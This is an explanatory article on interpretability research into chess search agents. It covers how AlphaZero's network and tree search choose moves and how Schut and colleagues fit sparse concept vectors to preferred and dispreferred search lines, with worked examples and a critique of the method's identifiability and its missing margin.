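# Extracting Interpretable Concept Directions from Game-Playing Search Agents

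## How a search agent picks a move, and what a direction in its network is

A concept direction is a vector in a neural network's activation space that researchers take to represent a single idea, such as pressure on the enemy king or a lasting weakness in the pawns. Most work on these directions starts from ideas people can already name, but a smaller line of research, developed around chess programs, starts from the program's own choices. Programs like AlphaZero pick moves by combining a neural network with a search that ranks possible continuations. Researchers use this ranking to find directions that may correspond to the ideas behind a plan.

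The central work comes from a group at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It appeared first as a preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, and later in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. The group started from the idea that a program far stronger than any person may contain chess knowledge that no person has. Players had mostly looked for that knowledge by using engines to evaluate particular positions. Schut and colleagues looked for it inside the network, then tested whether four of the world's best grandmasters could learn it from examples. Following their work requires knowing how the program picks a move and what it means for a direction to represent an idea.

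### One move, step by step

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone, by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. AlphaZero uses a separate network for each game, though all three share a design. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. Everything below concerns chess.

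The program has two parts, a policy-value network and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The network takes a position *s* and returns a list **p** of probabilities, one for each possible move, and a number *v*, the predicted result for the player to move, on a scale from −1 (loss) through 0 (draw) to +1 (win). Guided by the network, MCTS builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are the moves and replies that could follow.

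The search consists of many short simulations. Each one starts at the root and walks down the tree, and at every position along the way it takes the move *a* with the highest value of

U(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) gives the rule in this form. N(s,a) counts how often earlier simulations took move *a* from position *s*, and the sum under the root adds these counts over all moves *b* from that position, giving the total number of visits so far. Q(s,a) is the average result of the simulations that took the move. P(s,a) is the probability the network gave the move when it first evaluated the position. The constant c sets how much weight that probability gets relative to the simulation results. A move therefore scores well if its results so far are good, or if the network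 gave it a high probability and the search has not yet tried it much.

Some invented numbers show the rule at work. Take c = 1 and a position with three sensible moves, A, B and C, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After 16 simulations the visits stand at 10, 5 and 1, and the average results at 0.10, 0.30 and −0.20. The square root of 16 is 4, so

- U(A) = 0.10 + 0.6 × 4/11 ≈ 0.32
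- U(B) = 0.30 + 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.50
- U(C) = −0.20 + 0.1 × 4/2 = 0

and the next simulation goes through B, although the network's first preference was A.

The simulation continues down the tree in the same way until it reaches a position not yet in the tree, where it stops and runs the network once. The probabilities **p** become the P values for the moves from the new position, and *v* replaces playing the game out to the end. The program then passes *v* back up the path, adding one to each move's visit count and updating its average. The sign of *v* flips at each step, because a result that is good for White is bad for Black. Suppose the simulation through B returns 0. B's average falls from 0.30 to 0.25, its visit count rises to 6, and its U drops to about 0.43, which is still the highest of the three. If the averages then stayed the same, B would receive roughly 70 of the first 100 visits.

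When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits. During training, it instead samples moves in proportion to their visits, which makes the games more varied. Visit counts are more reliable than averages because a move tried once can have a misleadingly high average, and the search keeps returning to a move only if its average stays high. This focus on promising moves also explains how AlphaZero can search so few positions. Silver and colleagues report that it searches 80 thousand a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

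Training closes the loop between the two parts. For every position in its practice games the program stores the search's distribution of visits, π, and the final result, *z*. It then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from the visits the search ended up with. The third discourages large parameters, and its c is a different constant from the one in the selection rule. The second term matters most for what follows, because it pushes the network to produce in one pass what the search needed many simulations to work out. This gives some reason to expect traces of the search's findings in the network's activations. However, the network's output never matches the search's result entirely. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022),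 in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied the network with the search switched off, and they point out that the move it rates highest is not necessarily the one the full program would play.

### The networks under study

The input to AlphaZero's network is a list of 7,616 numbers that encode the current board, some preceding positions and details such as castling rights. It presents the board from the side of the player to move, so the point of view alternates from one position in a line of play to the next. A stack of 19 residual blocks then processes the input. A residual block computes a correction and adds it to whatever came in, which McGrath and colleagues write as

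z_{d+1} = z_d + f_d(z_d)

where z_d is the list of activations at depth d and f_d is the function that the block has learned. Since each block adds to its input, the format stays the same all the way up: 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations.

After layer 19 the network splits. In the numbering that Schut and colleagues use in the preprint, layers 20 to 22 form the value head, the part that produces *v*, and layers 23 and 24 form the policy head, which produces **p**. The value head narrows quickly, with 64 activations at layer 20 and 256 at layer 21. Layer 23 in the policy head keeps the full 16,384. Schut and colleagues look for new concepts in layers 19 and 23, the last shared layer and the first one that serves only the choice of move. (McGrath and colleagues, like *Learning to Play*, count 20 layers in the stack where Schut and colleagues count 19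 blocks, probably because the higher figure includes the step that first converts the input. Layer numbers in different papers may be off by one.)

Schut and colleagues say that they cannot share AlphaZero's code or games, which are proprietary, so most later work has moved to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. Like AlphaZero, Leela trains on its own games, uses its network's probabilities to steer a tree search, and plays the most visited move. Its networks have changed over the years. Poupart describes one with a residual stack like AlphaZero's and three outputs: move probabilities, separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and an estimate of how many moves remain. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines a Leela network that is a transformer, the architecture used in language models. It has 15 layers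 and treats each square of the board as a token, with 768 numbers per square, which makes 49,152 activations per layer. Because a direction belongs to one layer of one network, a list of 16,384 numbers fitted to AlphaZero's layer 19 has no meaning in Leela, although the method used to find it can carry over.

### Directions, scores and probes

The list of activations that a position produces at one layer is its latent representation at that layer, written *z*. We can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. A direction in that space is another list of the same length, *v* (from here on, *v* means this vector, not the network's forecast). The inner product vᵀz, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, measures how far the point lies along the direction. When the direction stands for a concept, the inner product is the position's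 concept score.

Suppose a toy layer with three activations produces z = (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) for one position and z = (0.5, 2.0, 1.0) for another. Along the direction v = (1, −0.5, 0), the first position scores 2.0 − 0.25 + 0 = 1.75 and the second scores 0.5 − 1.0 + 0 = −0.5, so the first has more of whatever v represents. The third activation doesn't affect either score because its entry in v is zero. A direction with many zeros is called sparse, and sparse directions are attractive because they involve only a few of the thousands of activations in a real layer.

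The usual way to find a direction is to train a linear probe. Researchers first write the concept as a function of the position. For the bishop pair, an example in McGrath and colleagues, the function returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 if not. McGrath and colleagues then fitted weights *w* so that wᵀz plus a constant predicts the function's value from the activations *z*, and these fitted weights are the direction. For yes-or-no concepts, the sum also goes through a function that maps it into the range from 0 to 1. A penalty on the size of the weights keeps most of them near zero, and the network stays frozen while the probe is trained. They fitted each probe to as many as 100,000 positions and tested it on held-out ones.

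The activations are a fixed function of the position, so they cannot contain any information about the bishops that the position did not. But the network can rearrange that information so that a simple weighted sum can pick it out, and probe accuracy measures how far it has done so. McGrath and colleagues therefore compare each probe with one trained on the raw input and one trained on the activations of a network with random weights. A probe that beats both baselines shows that the information can be easily recovered from the activations, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that such methods establish correlation, not causation.

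All of this assumes that the network encodes a concept along a single direction, so that more of the concept means a higher score. This assumption is usually called linearity. Schut and colleagues call it strong, but defend it by noting that linear methods have recovered a wide range of concepts from networks in several fields. They accept that they may miss concepts encoded in other ways.

A linear probe can miss a concept even when the layer contains all the information needed to work it out. Suppose each side has one bishop left. A bishop stays on squares of one colour for the whole game, and chess players care whether the two bishops are on opposite colours because such endings are often drawn. Suppose also that a layer has just two activations, the first equal to 1 if White's bishop is on light squares and 0 otherwise, and the second defined the same way for Black's. The bishops are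 on opposite colours at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and on the same colour at (0, 0) and (1, 1). A direction (v₁, v₂) picks out the opposite-colour cases only if their scores, v₁ and v₂, both exceed some threshold *t* and the other two scores do not. Since (0, 0) scores 0, *t* must be at least 0. But then the score of (1, 1), which is v₁ + v₂, also exceeds *t*, so no direction works. A later layer could compute the combination and store it as a single activation, which a probe would find. Failing to find a direction at one layer is therefore little evidence that the network lacks the concept.

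### Concepts that unfold over several moves

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. It must help somebody do a task to count as knowledge, and contain nothing superfluous to count as a unit. They call a concept static if it is present or absent in any single position, as the bishop pair is, and dynamic if it shows only over a sequence of positions. In the preprint they illustrate the difference with driving, where one moment is enough to see that a car is on a highway, but it takes several to see that it is accelerating.

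Schut and colleagues look for dynamic concepts because of how they think about plans. They define a plan as a deliberate sequence of actions that serves one or more concepts, where "deliberate" means only that there is some underlying reason for the sequence. Every plan has the same final aim, the best available result, but it also has local aims that depend on the position, such as winning a particular piece or controlling more of the board. Schut and colleagues assume that plans in similar situations share such local aims and so give rise to similar concepts. This is a substantial assumption, because if every good plan were good for a different reason, there would be no common direction to find.

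An example from Schut and colleagues shows why the starting position alone may not be enough. White's queen and rooks are gathered on the side of the board where Black's king is weakened, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, which Schut and colleagues say is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The retreat takes pressure off Black's king and the regrouping is slow, so the plan's purpose becomes clear only in later positions.

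The line AlphaZero chose and the line it rejected start from the same position, so at that point they have the same latent representation and the same score on any direction. Nothing computed from that position alone can distinguish the two lines, so one has to follow them until they diverge and compare the activations at later positions. Poupart similarly argues that interpretability methods that rely on a single hidden state cannot capture multi-step planning. That may be a little too strong, since Sandmann and colleagues, building on earlier work, find that Leela's network already represents some future moves while processing the current position.

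The remaining problem is that someone must define and label a concept before a probe can find it, which rules out any concept that nobody has thought of. Human concepts may also fit least well in the layers where the network does its most advanced work. In another chess network, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could detect human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*).

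The search tree can supply labels without an annotator. From any position, it contains a preferred line, which is the sequence of moves the search favours, and many dispreferred lines, which have clearly lower values or visit counts. Schut and colleagues use this ordering as the label. They look for a direction along which positions in the preferred line score higher than those in a dispreferred line, without having to specify beforehand what the direction represents. They can produce as many labelled pairs as they have positions to search.

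However, these labels carry less information than human ones. A person who labels a position "bishop pair" names the concept, whereas the search shows only that one line scored higher than another, possibly for several reasons at once. The ranking is also not an independent check on the network, because it depends on values from the same network whose activations are under study. If the network misjudges a type of position and the search does not look far enough ahead to correct the mistake, the label will also be wrong.

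## Fitting a direction to preferred and dispreferred lines

Schut and colleagues turn the search's ranking of lines into a set of inequalities, then look for the sparsest vector that satisfies all of them. They built a new method partly to study the network and the search together. Another reason was that many existing techniques, such as saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output), are designed for continuous inputs, but some of AlphaZero's inputs can only be 0 or 1.

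For a single vector, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Take a position from AlphaZero's own games where two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, choose different moves.
2. Run MCTS from that position and take the preferred line, to a depth of 5 or 10.
3. From the same tree, take dispreferred lines that leave the preferred line at various depths. Keep only those that fall short of it by at least 0.20 in value, by 10% in visits, or both.
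4. Run every position on these lines through the network and record the activations at the chosen layer.
5. Require the concept score to be higher on the preferred line than on the dispreferred one at each depth.
6. Of all the vectors that meet these requirements, choose the one with the smallest L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

### Choosing the positions

Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that AlphaZero acquired late in training, since these are more likely to be complex and unfamiliar to people, so they took two versions from its training history that differ by 75 points on chess's Elo rating scale. By the usual formula, the stronger version can expect about 0.61 points a game against the weaker, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. (The preprint gives 0.68, which would correspond to a lead of about 130 points.) Schut and colleagues then kept the positions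 from AlphaZero's games where the two versions ranked different moves first, which left 3,974 positions from 1,308 games. They compare the idea to contrastive decoding, a technique for language models that favours words that are likely under a strong model but not under a weaker one.

This is a sensible but rough way to find positions where late training made a difference. It compares the two networks without search, so it picks up differences in their immediate move choices. The stronger network may also be wrong in any given position, since the weaker one would still score about 40% against it. Where two moves are equally good, a tiny change in the probabilities can make the networks disagree.

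Schut and colleagues also use the weaker version's move to choose positions but not to choose lines. They define a dispreferred line by its value and visits in the search tree. Suppose the stronger network prefers move A and the weaker one prefers B. The dispreferred line could begin with C, a blunder that both versions would reject. The resulting vector would then reflect why A is better than C, which AlphaZero may have learned very early.

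### Why the search might prefer a line

In the preferred line, each player in turn takes the move with the highest estimated value. That is the mathematical reason for the preference, and Schut and colleagues point out that many conceptual reasons may lie behind it. They sort these into three kinds:

- **Active planning.** The preferred line increases the presence of some concept, such as the activity of the pieces.
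- **Prophylactic planning.** The preferred line avoids increasing the presence of some concept. Their example is a plan that avoids losing a piece. (Prophylaxis is the chess term for preventing something before it becomes a threat.)
- **Random choice.** Both lines contain every concept to the same degree and end in positions of about equal value, so the preference is arbitrary.

The gaps in step 3 are meant to remove random choices. On AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1, a gap of 0.20 in value equals a tenth of a point in the expected result, which is a substantial difference between two lines of play. However, a large gap doesn't guarantee a general reason for it. The preferred line might easily pass the test by winning a pawn through a tactical accident that will never recur. Schut and colleagues also look for only one concept per plan and leave the relation between several concepts in the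 same plan to future work.

For prophylactic planning they reverse the inequality, so that the preferred line must have the lower score. If a vector v scores higher on the preferred line, then −v scores lower on it by the same amount, and the two have the same L1 norm. Reversing every inequality therefore gives the same solution with its signs flipped. "Keeps the pieces safe" and "avoids losing a piece" can be the same axis, and whether we call the plan active or prophylactic depends on which end we name. The distinction matters more when one problem contains several dispreferred lines, because a single vector then has to separate all of them from the preferred line with the same sign, even though one may be worse because it allows an attack and another because it gains no space.

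### The constraints

Write z⁺ₜ for the activations at depth t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for those at the same depth of a dispreferred line that branches off at depth j. The problem that Schut and colleagues print is

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that vᵀz⁺ₜ ≥ vᵀz⁻ₜ,ⱼ for all t ≤ T and j ≤ T̃

where T is the depth of the preferred line and T̃ is the last depth at which they look for a branch. Each inequality is a contrast constraint. The L1 norm is their way of keeping the concept free of anything superfluous, because minimising it tends to set many entries to exactly zero.

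The problem is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two vectors that satisfy all the constraints also satisfies them, and that the norm has no local minimum where a solver could get stuck. It can also be rewritten as a linear program, which standard software solves reliably even with thousands of unknowns. Schut and colleagues don't claim that using convex optimisation is new, and they note that many existing methods for finding concept vectors are close to convex problems too.

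Comparing positions at the same depth ensures that both lines have had the same number of moves, so a direction can't separate preferred from dispreferred positions merely by tracking how far the game has advanced. It also ensures that the same player is to move in both positions, so the network receives both boards as input from the same side's perspective.

Schut and colleagues use several dispreferred lines to cut down the number of vectors that fit. They hope that this reduces noise, and that it makes a polysemantic vector, one that responds to several unrelated ideas, less likely. Their usual rule is T̃ = T − 5, so that even the last branch has some depth to it. With T = 10, the branches leave at depths 0 to 5. With T = 5, there is only the branch at the root. (This follows the PNAS version, which numbers the root 0. The preprint numbers it 1, and the rule would then leave a line of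 depth 5 with no branches at all.)

A line that branches off at depth j first differs from the preferred line at depth j + 1. With one dispreferred line per branching point, T = 10 gives 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 = 45 comparisons between different positions, and T = 5 gives 5. The vector has 16,384 entries at layer 19, so the constraints alone are far from enough to determine it.

These constraints all come from the search tree of one starting position. Schut and colleagues also write that a vector was learned from games in which AlphaZero carried out similar plans, which might mean they pooled several positions, but the printed formula has no index for starting positions. They report that some of the vectors apply to only one position, which would be expected if each vector comes from a single tree.

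### Whose point of view

Because the network's view of the board alternates between the players, a direction can change its meaning from one depth to the next. Suppose White is to move at the root and v measures king safety for the player to move. The score then describes White's king at depths 2 and 4, and Black's at depths 1, 3 and 5. If White plans to attack while staying safe, the preferred line should score higher than the dispreferred line at even depths and lower at odd depths. Requiring a higher score at every depth would rule out v, even though it describes the plan.

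Schut and colleagues therefore fit two variants. The "both" variant applies the constraint at every depth and suits concepts that don't depend on whose turn it is, such as how blocked the centre is. The "single" variant applies it at every second depth, so the board always appears from the same player's side. In the count above, keeping only the even depths reduces the 45 comparisons to 24, and the five to two.

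The "single" variant does not resolve a related difficulty with the branches where the opponent chooses. Say the preferred line is worth +0.4 to White. If White goes wrong at the root, the value might drop to +0.1. If Black goes wrong at depth 1, it might rise to +0.7. Both of these are dispreferred lines, since in each a player has chosen a worse move than was available. If White is trying to put pressure on Black's king, White's mistake could easily leave that pressure lower than in the preferred line, and Black's mistake could easily leave it higher. But the formula as printed requires it to be lower in both cases.

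This may help by excluding directions that merely track how well White is doing, but it could also exclude White's actual plan. A reimplementation could avoid the conflict by leaving out the opponent's branches, or by reversing the inequality on them when fitting a concept that belongs only to White.

### The version for labelled concepts

To check the method against concepts people already know, Schut and colleagues also fit static concepts, using positions labelled by whether the concept is present. In the preprint, every position with the concept must score at least as high as every position without it:

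minimise ‖v‖₁ such that vᵀz⁺ ≥ vᵀz⁻ for every z⁺ in Z⁺ and every z⁻ in Z⁻

Z⁺ and Z⁻ are the sets of activations from the positive and negative examples. A hundred of each gives 10,000 inequalities. Satisfying them all requires a single threshold that separates the two sets. This is stricter than the dynamic version, which compares each position only with its counterpart at the same depth.

The PNAS article gives a simpler example of a static constraint, vᵀz ≥ 0 for each position where the concept is present. This constraint doesn't apply to positions without the concept. If the activations are never negative, as is usual in networks of this kind, any vector without negative entries satisfies it. It would need a further condition involving negative examples to be useful, so the preprint's version is easier to understand.

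The static version closely resembles the concept activation vector, which Been Kim, one of Schut's co-authors, had introduced with other colleagues. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes the method. Researchers collect examples of a concept and a set of negative or random examples, train a linear classifier to tell their activations apart, and take the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them. Such a classifier can usually misclassify a few examples if that improves the overall fit. The constraints in Schut and colleagues' formula allow no exceptions, so one misleading pair can change the answer or leave the problem without a useful one. Gupta and Narayanan note that a concept activation vector depends on which random examples are chosen, and Schut and colleagues' method depends in the same way on the choice of dispreferred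 lines.

### The zero vector and the missing margin

As printed, all of these problems have the same trivial solution, v = 0. Every score is then 0, every constraint holds as 0 ≥ 0, and the L1 norm is at its minimum, 0. A solver given exactly this problem should return the zero vector for every position in every game.

Neither the preprint nor the PNAS version states a condition that would prevent this, and because AlphaZero's code is not public, outsiders can't check what the solver received. Schut and colleagues report vectors that distinguish one line from another, which the zero vector can't do. Their program must therefore have included an additional condition, which they probably left out when writing up the method. The omission is small, but anyone who wants to repeat the work has to supply the missing condition.

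Replacing ≥ with > would not be enough. If some vector satisfied all the strict inequalities, half of that vector would satisfy them too and have half the norm, so there would be no smallest solution. The usual remedy is a margin. Write δ = z⁺ − z⁻ for the difference between the activations of the two lines at the same depth, and require

vᵀδ ≥ 1

for each pair. The zero vector now fails, because 0 is less than 1. Support vector machines, a standard family of classifiers, use the same device. The number 1 has no special meaning: a margin of 2 would double every entry of v and leave its direction unchanged.

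If the constraints include a margin, they must exclude the positions that the two lines share before they diverge. At those positions δ is zero, so vᵀδ ≥ 1 is impossible. The printed constraints cover all depths up to T and thus include the shared positions, which is harmless only without a margin.

### A worked example

Take a toy layer with three activations and compare a preferred line with a dispreferred one at three depths. All the numbers are invented.

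| Depth | z⁺ (preferred) | z⁻ (dispreferred) | δ = z⁺ − z⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 2) | (2, −1, 0) |
| 2 | (7, 0, 1) | (5, 0, 2) | (2, 0, −1) |
| 3 | (1, 3, 0) | (2, 3, 2) | (−1, 0, −2) |

Start with the first two depths only. We want the smallest |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| such that

- 2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1
- 2v₁ − v₃ ≥ 1

The first activation is 2 higher on the preferred line at both depths, so v = (0.5, 0, 0) satisfies both constraints. Its norm is 0.5. No vector with a smaller norm satisfies both, because 2v₁ − v₂ must be at least 1 and is at most twice the norm. The solution is also unique, because 2v₁ − v₂ can reach 1 at a norm of 0.5 only if every entry except the first is 0.

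The second activation is lower on the preferred line at depth 1, and the third is lower at depth 2. Both help distinguish the lines, but minimising the L1 norm gives them zero weight because the first activation can separate the lines with a smaller total absolute weight. Minimising the sum of squares instead would use all three activations, giving about (0.44, −0.11, −0.11).

Now add depth 3, where the first activation is lower on the preferred line. The new constraint is

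- −v₁ − 2v₃ ≥ 1

and the old solution fails it, since −0.5 − 0 = −0.5. The third activation can repair this. It is lower by 2 on the preferred line, so a negative entry there raises the preferred line's relative score. Keeping v₁ = 0.5, we need −0.5 − 2v₃ ≥ 1, which means that v₃ can be at most −0.75. The candidate is v = (0.5, 0, −0.75), and it passes all three tests:

- Depth 1: 2 × 0.5 − 0 = 1
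- Depth 2: 2 × 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.75
- Depth 3: −0.5 + 2 × 0.75 = 1

Its norm is 1.25. To see that no vector does better, add 0.75 times the first constraint to 0.5 times the third:

0.75(2v₁ − v₂) + 0.5(−v₁ − 2v₃) = v₁ − 0.75v₂ − v₃ ≥ 1.25

The expression in the middle is at most |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃|, so the norm must be at least 1.25. A norm of exactly 1.25 requires v₂ = 0 and equality in the first and third constraints. These conditions fix v₁ and v₃, so this solution is also unique.

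Adding one pair of positions thus changed the direction from using a single activation to depending more on a different one. In a real tree, choosing a slightly different dispreferred line could have the same effect.

Under the final vector, the preferred line scores 0, 2.75 and 0.5 at the three depths, and the dispreferred line scores −1, 1 and −0.5. The preferred line scores higher at each depth, but its score at depth 1 is below the dispreferred line's score at depth 2. The fit never compares those two positions, so we should read a dynamic concept's scores as a comparison of two lines at a given depth, not as an absolute measure of how much of the concept a position contains.

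The method of excluding the zero vector can also affect the fitted direction. Instead of giving each pair a margin, one could keep the printed inequalities and require the three gaps to add up to 3. The smallest norm is then 1, but many vectors reach it, including (2/3, 0, −1/3) and (0, 0, −1). The first puts most of its weight on the first activation, which the second ignores. Two teams could therefore follow the published description, fill in the missing condition differently and get different concepts from the same search tree.

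### From vectors to puzzles

The fit produces many candidate vectors, which Schut and colleagues filter before showing any to chess players. For each vector, they collect prototypes, which for dynamic concepts are further positions where the search's preferred and dispreferred lines satisfy the same contrast constraints. They then test whether an earlier version of AlphaZero can learn from these prototypes, and whether the vector fits activations from AlphaZero's games better than those from human games. If a vector passes, they turn its prototypes into puzzles with AlphaZero's move as the solution. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried some of these puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's lines for them, and finally attempted new puzzles from the same concepts.

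## What the fit can and cannot determine

One search tree supplies at most a few dozen comparisons and the vector has 16,384 entries, so some vector would almost certainly satisfy every contrast constraint whatever the lines contained. Satisfying the constraints is therefore weak evidence that a vector has captured something about the plan behind the preferred line. The points below about sparsity, coordinates, sign and value follow from the printed formula, with a margin of 1 added to exclude the zero vector, and are not findings that Schut and colleagues report.

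### Almost any labels would fit

As before, δ is the difference between the activations of the two lines at the same depth, and each constraint is vᵀδ ≥ 1. If the differences are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), we can always find a v that gives each vᵀδ whatever value we choose, including 1 for all of them. With 45 differences in 16,384 dimensions, independence is easy to achieve. The constraints conflict only if some of the differences, multiplied by positive weights, add up to exactly zero.

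Swapping which line we call preferred in one comparison reverses the sign of that δ. With n comparisons there are 2ⁿ ways to assign the labels, and in 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many of them a single direction can satisfy. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) presents his theorem for separation without a threshold, which is the form that matches a contrast constraint. For n differences in d dimensions, the number is

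C(n, d) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1) ]

provided the differences are in general position, meaning that no d or fewer of them are linearly dependent.

The proof, which *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines, adds one difference at a time. Every assignment that worked before still works with at least one label for the new difference. It works with both labels if some vector that satisfies it is perpendicular to the new difference, because tilting that vector slightly one way or the other gives either sign. Being perpendicular uses up one dimension, so there are C(n, d−1) such assignments, and

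C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1)

In two dimensions, three differences allow 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 possible assignments, and four allow 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of 16. More generally, with n differences in d dimensions, every assignment works when n is no larger than d, and exactly half work when n = 2d. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that when n exceeds d by any fixed factor above two, the chance that a random assignment works shrinks exponentially with d.

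At layer 19, with n = 45, some vector satisfies every constraint for each of the 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) ways to choose the preferred line in each comparison. Even choices made by coin toss can be fitted, so success on the fitted lines is no evidence that the search's preferences have a common reason. Layer 20 has only 64 activations, but it can also fit 45 arbitrary labels.

Real activations are rarely in general position, and *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are then separable. This makes little difference here, because Schut and colleagues found that the activations from AlphaZero's games span 8,269 dimensions at layer 19, far more than the 45 comparisons from one search tree. If positions in the search lines span a similar number of dimensions, a single fit would need about 16,500 comparisons, pooled from some 370 search trees, before half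 of all random labellings could not be separated. The number could be higher, because positions from neighbouring lines are very similar and *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) reports that correlated patterns raise the limit.

The 10,000 inequalities in the static version of the method constrain the fit less than their number suggests, because they involve only 200 positions. Layer 19 has 16,384 activations, so a direction and a threshold can divide 200 independent points there in any way. The same fit would be informative in layer 20, which has 64 dimensions, because the upper bound in *Brains and pseudorandom generators* implies that fewer than one in a million random labellings of 200 points could be fitted there. At layer 19, only positions left out of the fit can show whether a direction has captured anything general.

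### Where the sparsity comes from

The constraints also leave the direction largely undetermined. With 45 independent differences, v can change along 16,384 − 45 = 16,339 dimensions without altering any of the gaps between the lines. Everything the constraints leave open depends on the L1 norm.

A related problem exists in language models, where researchers add a "steering vector" to the activations to change the output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that many geometrically different vectors have the same effect on behaviour, so the effect alone doesn't show that any one of them represents the concept. The paper leaves open whether a sparsity penalty would single out the right vector.

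In the chess method, a sparsity penalty usually singles out one vector, but the vector's sparsity reveals little about the concept. A linear program reaches its optimum at a vertex, a corner of the region that the constraints allow. This limits the number of non-zero entries in v. If we split each entry of v into a positive and a negative part, and add one variable per constraint for the amount by which its gap exceeds 1, the n constraints become n equations. A vertex of such a system has at most n non-zero variables. Each constraint whose gap exceeds 1 uses up one of these, so v has at most as many non-zero entries as there are constraints that hold exactly.

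The earlier worked example fits this rule because two of its three gaps were exactly 1 and its solution, (0.5, 0, −0.75), has two non-zero entries.

For lines of depth 10, a vector fitted to one tree thus has at most 45 non-zero entries out of 16,384. For lines of depth 5 it has at most five, and if the constraints apply only at every second depth, at most two. Coin-toss labels would give vectors just as sparse. A vector with few entries therefore shows mainly that the fit had few constraints, not that the concept contains nothing superfluous. (The limit would be higher if they pooled several trees. A solver might also return a blend of several vertices when they tie for the smallest norm.)

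The L1 norm also favours activations with a large numerical range. With a single comparison, producing a gap of 1 through activation i alone requires a weight of size 1/|δᵢ|, so the fit puts all the weight on whichever activation differs most between the lines. The size of that difference depends partly on arbitrary units. AlphaZero's residual blocks end in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so one could multiply a channel by 10 throughout the stack and adjust the weights that write to it and read from it without changing how the network plays. The L1 fit would then need a weight only one tenth as large on that channel, and might return a different concept. Dividing each activation by its standard deviation before fitting would remove this dependence.

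### One channel on one square

Even with the scales settled, the L1 solution depends on the choice of coordinate axes. For a single difference δ = (2, 1), the smallest L1 norm that gives a gap of 1 is 0.5, at v = (0.5, 0). If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that one lies along the sum of the two activations and the other along their difference, δ becomes about (2.12, 0.71) and all the weight goes to the first new axis. In the original coordinates, this solution is v = (1/3, 1/3), which points 45 degrees away from the first answer. Minimising the sum of squares instead gives (0.4, 0.2) whichever axes we use.

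There is some justification for expecting sparsity along the original axes. ReLU acts on each activation separately, so applying it along different axes would change what the network computes, and training can therefore favor storing some features in single activations. In a transformer like Leela's, no such function usually acts on the main stream of activations between blocks, so sparsity along the original axes is harder to justify there.

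In AlphaZero, each axis stands for one of 256 channels on one of 64 squares. Suppose a vector fitted to an attack on a kingside-castled king has two non-zero entries, for channel 40 on g7 and channel 112 on h6. Because the network applies the same weights to every square, a similar attack on the queenside would probably activate the same two channels on squares such as b7 and a6. The vector gives those squares no weight, so it would miss the second attack, even though a player would call both attacks the same idea.

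Still, an activation on one square need not describe only that square. Each residual block combines every square with its neighbours twice, so information can cross the board in four blocks. Layer 19 comes long after that, so the network could use h6 to store a fact about the whole position. Prototypes would help tell the two cases apart. If a vector's prototypes nearly all have the same pieces near the same squares, the vector is probably tied to a place on the board.

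One way to avoid the problem is to average each channel over the 64 squares and fit a vector to the 256 averages. The result can't depend on particular squares, but it also can't represent concepts where location matters, such as control of the centre. Since 256 is still far more than 45, a vector could still fit almost any labels.

### Active or prophylactic

Even with a margin, reversing the inequality for a prophylactic plan only flips the sign of v, since vᵀδ ≤ −1 is the same as (−v)ᵀδ ≥ 1. The fit therefore cannot show whether a plan is active or prophylactic. A researcher has to decide that before fitting or when interpreting the result.

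The constraints leave out the concept's level at the start of the plan. Suppose the root scores 3 along some direction v. In one tree, the preferred line reaches 5 while the dispreferred line stays at 3. In another, the preferred line stays at 3 while the dispreferred line falls to 1. The gap is 2 in both trees, so the constraints don't distinguish them, even though the preferred line raises the score in the first tree and only avoids a drop in the second. Measured along −v, the dispreferred line in the second tree rises from −3 to −1 and the preferred line avoids that increase. This matches Schut and colleagues' description of a prophylactic plan, one that avoids increasing the presence of a concept.

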